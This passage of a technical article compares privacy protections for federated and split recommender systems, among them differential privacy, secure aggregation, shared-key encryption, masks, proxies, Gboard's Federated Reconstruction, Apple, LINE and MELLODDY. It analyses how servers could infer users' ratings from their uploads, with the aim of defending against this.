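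Some of the lost accuracy comes from limiting how many ratings each user contributes. Even without noise, a limit of 50 raised the error from 0.785 to 0.812, which is about 40% of the total loss at a privacy budget of 10. The noise does most harm to predictions for rarely rated films, because it is equally strong for every film while the sums for these films are small. For a budget of 1, Chien and colleagues trained embeddings only for the 5% of films with the most ratings and predicted the user's own average for the rest. They did not count the many trial runs they used to choose such settings against the privacy budget.

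The test on MovieLens 20M also shows that the billboard idea extends to people who contributed nothing to training. The system computed each test user's embedding from the published item embeddings and part of that user's own history, then used it to recommend films. On a phone, the same calculation would send nothing to the server, so a user can have personalised recommendations without taking part in training.

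Jain and colleagues studied prediction in general, with a shared matrix U that turns d input features into k numbers and a private vector of k weights for each user. For normally distributed data, they proved that the average error is at most about

d³k⁵ / (ε²n²) + s²k/m,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of users, m the number of examples each one holds and s the noise already present in the data. The second term is the cost of learning k private weights from m examples. The first is mostly the cost of privacy, and doubling the number of users cuts it to a quarter.

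In a simulation with 50,000 users, 10 examples each, 50 features and k = 2, training with a privacy budget of about 5 gave an error comparable to training without privacy protection. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) argues that existing methods make restrictive assumptions about the data and rely on central processing, and proposes a federated algorithm with a better trade-off under weaker assumptions. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) proves that its method for learning common and personal parameters together achieves the best possible loss under joint differential privacy.

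### Does a local part reduce the noise?

For a fixed privacy budget, clipping cap and number of rounds, each shared number needs the same amount of noise whether or not the device also keeps part of the model local. But keeping a local part reduces how many numbers need noise, and it lets the device adapt to the noisy shared part without adding more noise.

The first benefit, less noise, depends on how much of the model the device keeps. The cap limits the length of the whole update, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of shared parameters. With a noise level of 1 on each parameter, the noise has a length of about 100 for 10,000 shared parameters and about 32 for 1,000. A FedPer device that keeps one layer and shares 16 blocks would therefore gain very little.

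An item embedding combines many people's ratings, so noise that hides one person's ratings can still leave the embedding usable. Ana's user embedding reflects only her own ratings, so noise strong enough to hide them would also hide her tastes from her own recommender. Chien and colleagues note that this is why useful recommendations under whole-user protection need the joint version of the guarantee. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) cites their work and that of Jain and colleagues as evidence that the billboard approach makes private methods significantly more accurate.

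In Jain and colleagues' simulation, a single private model for everybody did far worse than the split model even at large privacy budgets, but this mainly shows that the simulated users needed personal models. Their private weights came from a Gaussian distribution, presumably centred on zero, so their tastes would cancel out on average and the best single model would predict roughly zero for everyone, with or without noise. Testing how much noise the split saves would require a task on which one shared model also works reasonably well.

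The local part can also worsen the effect of noise. Jain and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a noisier shared part leads devices to compute poorer local parts, which then produce poorer updates to the shared part.

### What a sum hides

Secure aggregation protects users from the server without adding noise. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, one device in each pair adds a random number and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the server's sum. They no longer cancel if a phone drops out, so the devices share backup pieces in advance that let the server finish the sum.

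The protection depends on how many people contributed to each number in the sum, which can be far fewer than took part in the round. In the set of ten million ratings, the most popular 20% of films account for more than 85% of the ratings, so the other 8,500 or so films average at most about 175 ratings each from nearly 70,000 users. A random group of 500 devices would include about 1.3 raters of such a film on average. If devices send non-zero updates only for films their users rated, many of the sums will contain only one person's update.

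Suppose Dina is the only one of the 500 who rated two obscure films. The sums for these films are then just her uploads, such as (3, 6) and (1, 2). Their common direction suggests that they come from one person, and the server can use the whole-star rule to work out her vector and both ratings. The server doesn't know that this person is Dina, but a few ratings of obscure films may be enough to identify her. Padding reduces the risk. So does having every device send an update for every film, as in Ammad-ud-din and colleagues' recommender.

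An active server that can choose the participants could isolate Dina's update by comparing two sums, even though Pham and colleagues' method of isolating one person fails against a dot-product recommender. It would send London's catalogue of zeros to a group that includes Dina, then to the same group without her. Zero item embeddings leave every private vector unchanged, so the other devices would give the same replies both times, and the difference between the sums would be Dina's update. A minimum group size would not help, because both groups could have hundreds of members. This works only if each device always gives the same reply to the same model. Random batches or fresh negative samples would blur the difference, and noise would limit how much it could reveal.

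Secure aggregation also lets each device add less noise. If 1,000 devices add independent noise, the standard deviation of the total is about 32 times that of each device's noise, so each device can add about 1/32 of the noise that the sum needs. Without secure aggregation, each upload would need the full amount, and the average would be about 32 times noisier.

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) combines noise with secure aggregation. Each device adds noise to its gradient, then splits every number into random pieces that add up to it, for instance 7 into 12, −9 and 4. It sends each piece to a different intermediate server. Each of these servers adds up the pieces it receives and sends the total to the main server, which can reconstruct only the noisy sum. One compromised intermediate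 server reveals nothing, but all of them together could reconstruct any user's noisy gradient. Every piece is needed, so the round also stops if one intermediate server fails.

Wei and colleagues report much better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting numbers into pieces doesn't change their sum, so the improvement must come from adding less noise on each device. The strong privacy guarantee then applies to the sum, and each device depends on the others to add their share of the noise.

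### Encryption with a key that every user holds

Chai and colleagues proved that two uploads reveal a user's ratings, and proposed encrypting the uploads. Their system, FedMF, uses Paillier encryption, which is homomorphic. One user's device generates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and shares the secret key with the other users but not with the server. The server stores the encrypted item embeddings. Each device downloads and decrypts them, computes its gradient, encrypts it and sends it to the server, which subtracts it from the encrypted embeddings. The result is the same as without encryption, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

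Chai and colleagues timed one pass over 610 users on a single six-core machine, with embeddings of 100 numbers.

| Films | Updates for rated films only | Updates for every film |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 seconds | 91 seconds |
| 640 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2,560 | 6 minutes | 96 minutes |

In the slower version, which hides the list of rated films, one pass over a million users would take about 110 days on the same machine, if the time grows in proportion to the number of users. More machines would shorten this, since about 95% of the work is arithmetic on the server. Each user would still upload roughly 80 megabytes for 2,560 films. The tests used a 1,024-bit key, and the 2,048-bit keys that are now standard would make everything slower.

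A more basic problem is that all users share one key. Chai and colleagues assume that all users are honest and leave collusion to future work. A server operator who enrols one phone of its own, or persuades one user to hand over the key, can decrypt everything users have sent. Zhao, Cui and colleagues prefer noise partly because a shared key can't stop devices from eavesdropping on one another.

In FedMF, a curious user might be able to recover another user's ratings without intercepting anything. The server applies each user's gradient as it arrives and then offers the new item embeddings for download. Someone who downloaded them just before and just after Dina's upload could decrypt both versions and subtract one from the other to get her exact update. They could then recover her ratings with the same algebra that worked for the server. Applying the updates in large batches would make this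 much harder.

### Subtracting a private prediction first

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the overhead of encryption with *personalised masks*. Before federated training, each device trains a small model on its own user's ratings, using facts such as a film's genre. It subtracts this model's predictions from the real ratings and uses only the remainders in federated training. If the private model predicts 3.2 stars for a film that the user gave 5, the device trains on 1.8. To make a recommendation, it adds the private model's prediction to the federated model's.

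The masked system was more accurate than the unmasked one. On the MovieLens set of 100,000 ratings, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.949 to 0.922 with the best type of mask, and on ten million ratings it fell from 0.775 to 0.765. Part of the gain comes from extra facts about films and users, which the unmasked system did not use.

The privacy is harder to judge because Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't limit what a server can learn from the remainders. They call the masks "(ε, δ)-private", but these symbols don't refer to differential privacy. They prove that, with enough data, the private model's error will probably be within ε of the best this type of model can achieve.

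Users whose masks work well send their gradients unprotected, and the others use secure aggregation. The two-round algebra doesn't require ratings to be whole stars, so a server can still calculate exactly what remains of each rating after masking. Devices send updates only for films their users have rated, so the server gets a complete list of those films for everyone who sends unprotected gradients.

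In Yang and colleagues' tests, an attacker who had the remainders and knew the user's highest and lowest ratings could rarely recover more than half of that user's ratings closely. Another attacker tried to identify each person's favourite films. When it chose only a few, fewer than half were real favourites for most users. The study gives no score for random guessing, but someone picking a tenth of the films at random would find only about a tenth of the favourites, so a hit rate just under half could still be a large leak. The remainders are also largest where a rating is surprising given the film's genre, and those ratings may reveal the most about the person.

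### Random bits through a proxy

Minto and colleagues protect users from the server with noise added on the device and a *proxy*, an intermediary that hides who sent what. Their recommender is trained on views and uses item embeddings of five numbers. A phone computes its gradient for every film, picks one number from it at random and limits it to between −1 and 1. It then sends the number's position and a randomly drawn plus or minus. With a privacy budget of 2.5 per report, the chance of a plus is 92% if the number is 1, 54% if it is 0.1, and 8% if it is −1. The server learns almost nothing from one report, but it can estimate the average gradient by scaling and combining reports from many users. Because the phone chooses positions at random, they don't reveal what the user watched.

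The recommender did no better than chance when each user sent one report per round, so Minto and colleagues used 100 reports per user. The table shows how often a held-out film ranked in the top ten when compared with 99 films the user had not watched. Random guessing would score 0.10.

| Users | About 1,000 films | 5,000 films | About 10,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
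| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The system needs many users for each film, because a larger catalogue leaves fewer reports for each film when the total number of reports stays the same. On the full dataset, with about 75,000 users and 9,800 films, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.82 for training without privacy protection. A phone uploads only about 0.4 kilobytes per round.

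Privacy budgets add up across reports, so 100 reports at 2.5 each total 250 per round, and 5,000 over the 20 rounds of training. Neither total is a meaningful guarantee for a whole user. The practical protection comes from the proxy, which removes details such as the IP address, separates each user's reports and shuffles them with everybody else's, so the server can't tell which reports came from the same phone. Shuffling can strengthen the formal guarantee considerably, but Minto and colleagues did not calculate by how much.

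If the proxy and the server colluded, they would have up to 2,000 noisy bits from each user. Those bits depend on a private embedding of only five numbers, so they could be enough to estimate the embedding roughly.

### Choosing and combining protections

The methods differ in whom they protect against, and their costs fall in different places.

| Method | What the server receives | What can still leak | Reported cost |
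|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added centrally (Chien and colleagues) | The inputs to training, unless cryptography hides them | Very little to other users at a small budget; potentially everything to the server | Rating error up from 0.785 to 0.853 at a budget of 10 |
| Secure aggregation | The sum of many updates | Sums with few contributors, and differences between sums | Extra messages; no loss of accuracy |
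| Encryption with a shared key (Chai and colleagues) | Encrypted updates | Everything, if the server obtains one user's key | 96 minutes per pass for 610 users and 2,560 films |
| Personalised masks (Yang and colleagues) | Updates based on remainders | Which films a user rated, and the surprising ratings | No loss of accuracy |
| Random bits and a proxy (Minto and colleagues) | Shuffled, unlabelled bits | Probably a rough user embedding, if the proxy colludes | Hit ratio down from 0.82 to 0.51 |

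DPALS would work well with secure aggregation because the two quantities that need noise, Hⱼ and wⱼ, are sums over users. Each device could compute its own terms and add a share of the noise, and secure aggregation would combine the results. The server would then see only what is posted on the billboard. At a privacy budget of 1, the model for the dataset of ten million ratings had embeddings of 32 numbers for about 530 films. Each device would send roughly 300,000 numbers in each of two rounds, or a little over a megabyte per round before cryptographic overhead. At a budget of 10, with embeddings of 128 numbers and half the catalogue, the upload would be about 150 times larger.

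An active server could not defeat this protection by sending altered item embeddings, because each device caps its contribution whatever it receives. However, the server could still use fake devices. If only one of 1,000 participants were a real person, that person would be protected by only about 1/32 of the intended noise, so the design also needs a way to check that the other participants are real.

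## Deployed systems and what is known about them

In 2021 Google reported that it had added a recommender with private user embeddings to Gboard, its phone keyboard, which has hundreds of millions of users, to suggest GIFs and stickers. Unlike most of the designs described so far, its training method, Federated Reconstruction, does not require a phone to keep its user embedding between rounds.

### Building the local part afresh

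A phone in a population that large seldom takes part in training more than once. An embedding stored after one round is therefore usually out of date by the next, and people who never take part have no embedding at all. Singhal and colleagues solved both problems by having the device rebuild its local part whenever it needs one. Singhal (2021), in *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning*, describes a round in four steps:

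1. The server sends the current shared part to the chosen devices.
2. Each device gives its local part random starting values and trains it on some of the user's data, holding the shared part fixed.
3. The device then holds the local part fixed and trains the shared part, generally on the rest of the data.
4. It uploads only the change in the shared part, which the server averages with the others. The device can then discard the local part.

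TensorFlow's tutorial *Federated Reconstruction for Matrix Factorization* applies the method to 3,706 films, each with an embedding of 50 numbers. The server stores these 185,300 numbers and none about users. To get recommendations, a phone only has to compute its user's embedding from the film embeddings and the user's own ratings, so people who never took part in training can also have a personal model.

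Each round starts with the device rebuilding its local parameters, so training favours shared parameters that let it rebuild good ones quickly. Singhal reports that one step of gradient descent can be enough, even with about a million local parameters.

| Predicting ratings for people who were not in the training data | Rating error (RMSE) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 1.36 | 40.8% |
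| Ordinary federated averaging, which also sends user embeddings | 0.934 | 40.0% |
| Federated Reconstruction | 0.907 | 43.3% |

This comparison favours the new method, since standard matrix factorisation has no trained embedding for a new user. In the other published test, next-word prediction, the designers chose which of the network's layers to keep on the device. Federated Reconstruction reached 30.7% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for a single model shared by all users. Sharing the whole model and then fine-tuning it on each device reached 30.8%, but required devices to send all the parameters.

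Gboard's new split recommender raised the click-through rate on suggested expressions by 29.3%. This is good evidence that such a system can work on ordinary phones and that people like its suggestions, but click-through rates don't measure what the server could have worked out from the uploads.

### What rebuilding changes for privacy

The method that recovers a user's ratings from two rounds of uploads depends on knowing how the user embedding changed between them. In Federated Reconstruction the embedding starts again from random values, so the equation for that change no longer holds. The server may be able to use a different equation instead, based on the following reasoning, which is not a published result.

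In a dot-product recommender, each item's update is still a multiple of the user embedding. Taking several local gradient steps usually makes these updates less closely aligned, but here the user embedding stays fixed during the third stage, so with plain gradient descent every update remains parallel to it, however many steps the phone takes.

The server also knows the rule the phone uses to build the user embedding. Suppose Dina has rated two films 4 and 3, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Her phone starts from (0, 0) and takes one step of size 0.1 on these films, so her rebuilt embedding is 0.1 × (4, 3) = (0.4, 0.3). If the phone uses the same two films to update the shared part, the errors are 3.6 and 2.7, and it uploads (1.44, 1.08) and (1.08, 0.81).

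For unknown ratings a and b, the same procedure would produce uploads of 0.09a × (a, b) and 0.09b × (a, b). The server can therefore solve 0.09a² = 1.44 and 0.09b² = 0.81 to get ratings of 4 and 3. This takes one round, and the server doesn't need to assume that ratings are whole stars.

The real method starts from random values that the server does not know. If those values were (0.05, −0.05), about as far from zero as the starting values in TensorFlow's tutorial, the server would calculate 4.19 and 2.79, which still round to 4 and 3. A local part with a million random starting values would be much harder to guess, unless the app generated them from a seed that the server also had.

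Using separate data for the two steps helps somewhat, because the items used to fit the embedding then don't affect the upload directly, but they still affect it through the embedding.

An active server could do even better with London's catalogue of zeros. The rebuilding step would then have no effect, so the phone would keep its random starting vector, which reveals nothing about Dina's tastes. However, the sizes of her uploads would still be in the ratio of her ratings, 4 to 3. On a whole-star scale, that ratio reveals the ratings, as it did with a stored vector.

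Gboard learns from which expressions people use, not from star ratings, so a server would have to search for the data instead of solving for it. In their search, Pham and colleagues had to estimate a user embedding along with the clicks. Against Federated Reconstruction, each guess about the clicks would also determine the embedding, apart from its random start, so the attacker would have less to guess. Nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack on this method, as Yuan, Deng and Pham and their colleagues all tested other systems.

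### Protections that Google could add

Singhal and colleagues make no formal privacy claim for the basic method. They write that it "may naturally provide a degree of protection" against attacks that reconstruct data from gradients. They add that the most sensitive applications may combine it with differential privacy or secure aggregation on the shared part to obtain provable guarantees. Singhal's account of the Gboard recommender mentions neither technique.

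The method would suit differential privacy well because it fits the billboard model and devices upload fewer numbers that need noise. But users get that protection only if Google applied differential privacy, and an outsider cannot tell from these publications whether it did.

Training logs from other Gboard models also suggest that a phone can take part more than once. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's earlier federated system. A Japanese language model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, drawn from 8.5 million different phones, so each phone took part in more than two rounds on average. For an English model, a phone could have taken part up to eight times in 5,000 rounds. Those rounds were at least 561 apart, so the model had changed a good deal in between, but each extra upload gives a server that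 keeps the uploads another set of equations about the same person.

### Personalisation at Apple and LINE

Apple's system for news and speech recognition sends much less to the server. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a news feature that scores articles on the phone using the user's reading history. All users share a few settings, such as how quickly an old article's score decays. The server sends out ranges for these settings. Each phone tries random combinations, checks how well they predict which articles its user opened, and returns only the settings and the resulting errors. Apple then narrows the ranges and repeats the process. In live tests, two rounds of tuning raised daily article views by 1.98% and 1.87%.

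Paulik and colleagues argue that this exposes users less than federated learning does, because a few settings and an error contain far less information than a model update. This is plausible, but one iteration produced millions of results from thousands of phones, so each phone must have sent hundreds of errors or more on average, all calculated from the same user's reading history.

Apple's speech recogniser builds a personal vocabulary on the phone from sources such as contacts, search history and frequently visited places. The vocabulary stays there, but the phone sends its recognition result to the server, which combines it with the result from a general recogniser. On 1,504 requests where the personal vocabulary changed the outcome, the share of wrong words fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. Because the service needs the transcript, the server still receives any personal words in it, such as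 a friend's unusual name when the user asks to call them.

For tasks that train neural networks, Apple's phones add noise to their updates and encrypt them, and the server adds more noise to the finished model. Paulik and colleagues describe the noise added on the phones as a relaxed version of local differential privacy, but do not state its privacy budget. They did not adopt secure aggregation, partly because its overhead grows with the square of the number of devices.

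A sticker recommender in LINE, a messaging app, looks similar to Gboard's, but the company holds each user's preference data. LINE's *Improvement to sticker suggestions using privacy preservation technologies* (2023) explains that phones train a ranking model on the stickers people send, add noise to it and upload it without a user identifier. The server computes the preference data from sticker downloads and purchases, and the phone fetches them to rank its suggestions. Noise and federation therefore protect the record of what people send, but not the preference data. A footnote says that the technology "does not immediately improve privacy", because the company's existing rules for handling data stay the same.

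### Private heads at ten drug companies

The deployed system with the clearest evidence about leakage is MELLODDY, a European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a joint model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports that the companies shared the lower part of the network, while each company kept its own head private because its tests were a trade secret. The project ran for three years, and the joint models were typically 4% better than a company's own model at classifying molecules as active or inactive.

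Its risk analysis tested whether an attacker could tell that a company had used a particular molecule. An attack using a single company's update was right more than 90% of the time, even though the heads were kept private. This is unsurprising because the network's first shared layer takes a list of chemical features as input, so an update reveals which features were present, much as it reveals the typed words in McMahan and colleagues' example.

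The partners therefore added secure aggregation. The companies also applied a common mask that the server could not remove, so the server saw neither the individual updates nor their sum. They rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much.

A participant can still test whether the combined model was trained on a particular molecule, and so learn that one of the other companies probably used it. If a company left between rounds, comparing the models before and after would show whether that company had used the molecule. To prevent this, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. Such contracts can work among ten known firms, but a keyboard maker cannot make millions of phones stay connected.

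An outside security firm, Cirosec, also audited whether the platform was secure enough to handle confidential data, and at least three of the companies had to review every later change to the code. Such an audit can find a misconfigured server or a stolen password, whereas the membership test measured what the system leaks when it works as designed.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Independent researchers have attacked the next-word prediction model used in Gboard. Phones shared all of this model's parameters, unlike in a split model. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) shows that whoever receives a phone's updates can recover, with high accuracy and under a wide range of conditions, the words its user typed. This is strong evidence against relying on federation alone, but the attack was not tested on the expression recommender, which keeps the user embedding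 on the phone.

Outsiders have had little chance to check deployed systems for themselves. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in Google's earlier system, phone owners could inspect the software on their own devices only with substantial effort and could not verify what the server did. Companies' published figures do not fully make up for this. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that industry disclosures of privacy parameters are not transparent enough, and that the privacy budgets companies use vary more widely than those in academic research.

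Google's newer system moves training data off the device. Phones encrypt the data and upload them to *trusted execution environments*, server hardware designed to keep its contents hidden even from the operator and to prove which program it is running. Each upload carries a policy that names the programs allowed to read it. Google publishes the policies and programs in a public log, so outside experts can check that the programs add the promised noise before releasing a model.

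In a test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained this way worked as well as the existing model while using a third of its privacy budget. Epsilon falls from about 6.1 to 3.4 under the formula Chien and colleagues used, with a failure chance of one in 100,000. Outsiders can verify this noise level, unlike any reported for the split systems described above.

The guarantee depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues note that the current generation has known security limitations. They don't say whether the expression recommender has moved to the new system. If it has, the secure hardware could rebuild each person's embedding, use it and delete it. The user's privacy would then depend on the hardware and the noise rather than on the embedding staying on the phone.
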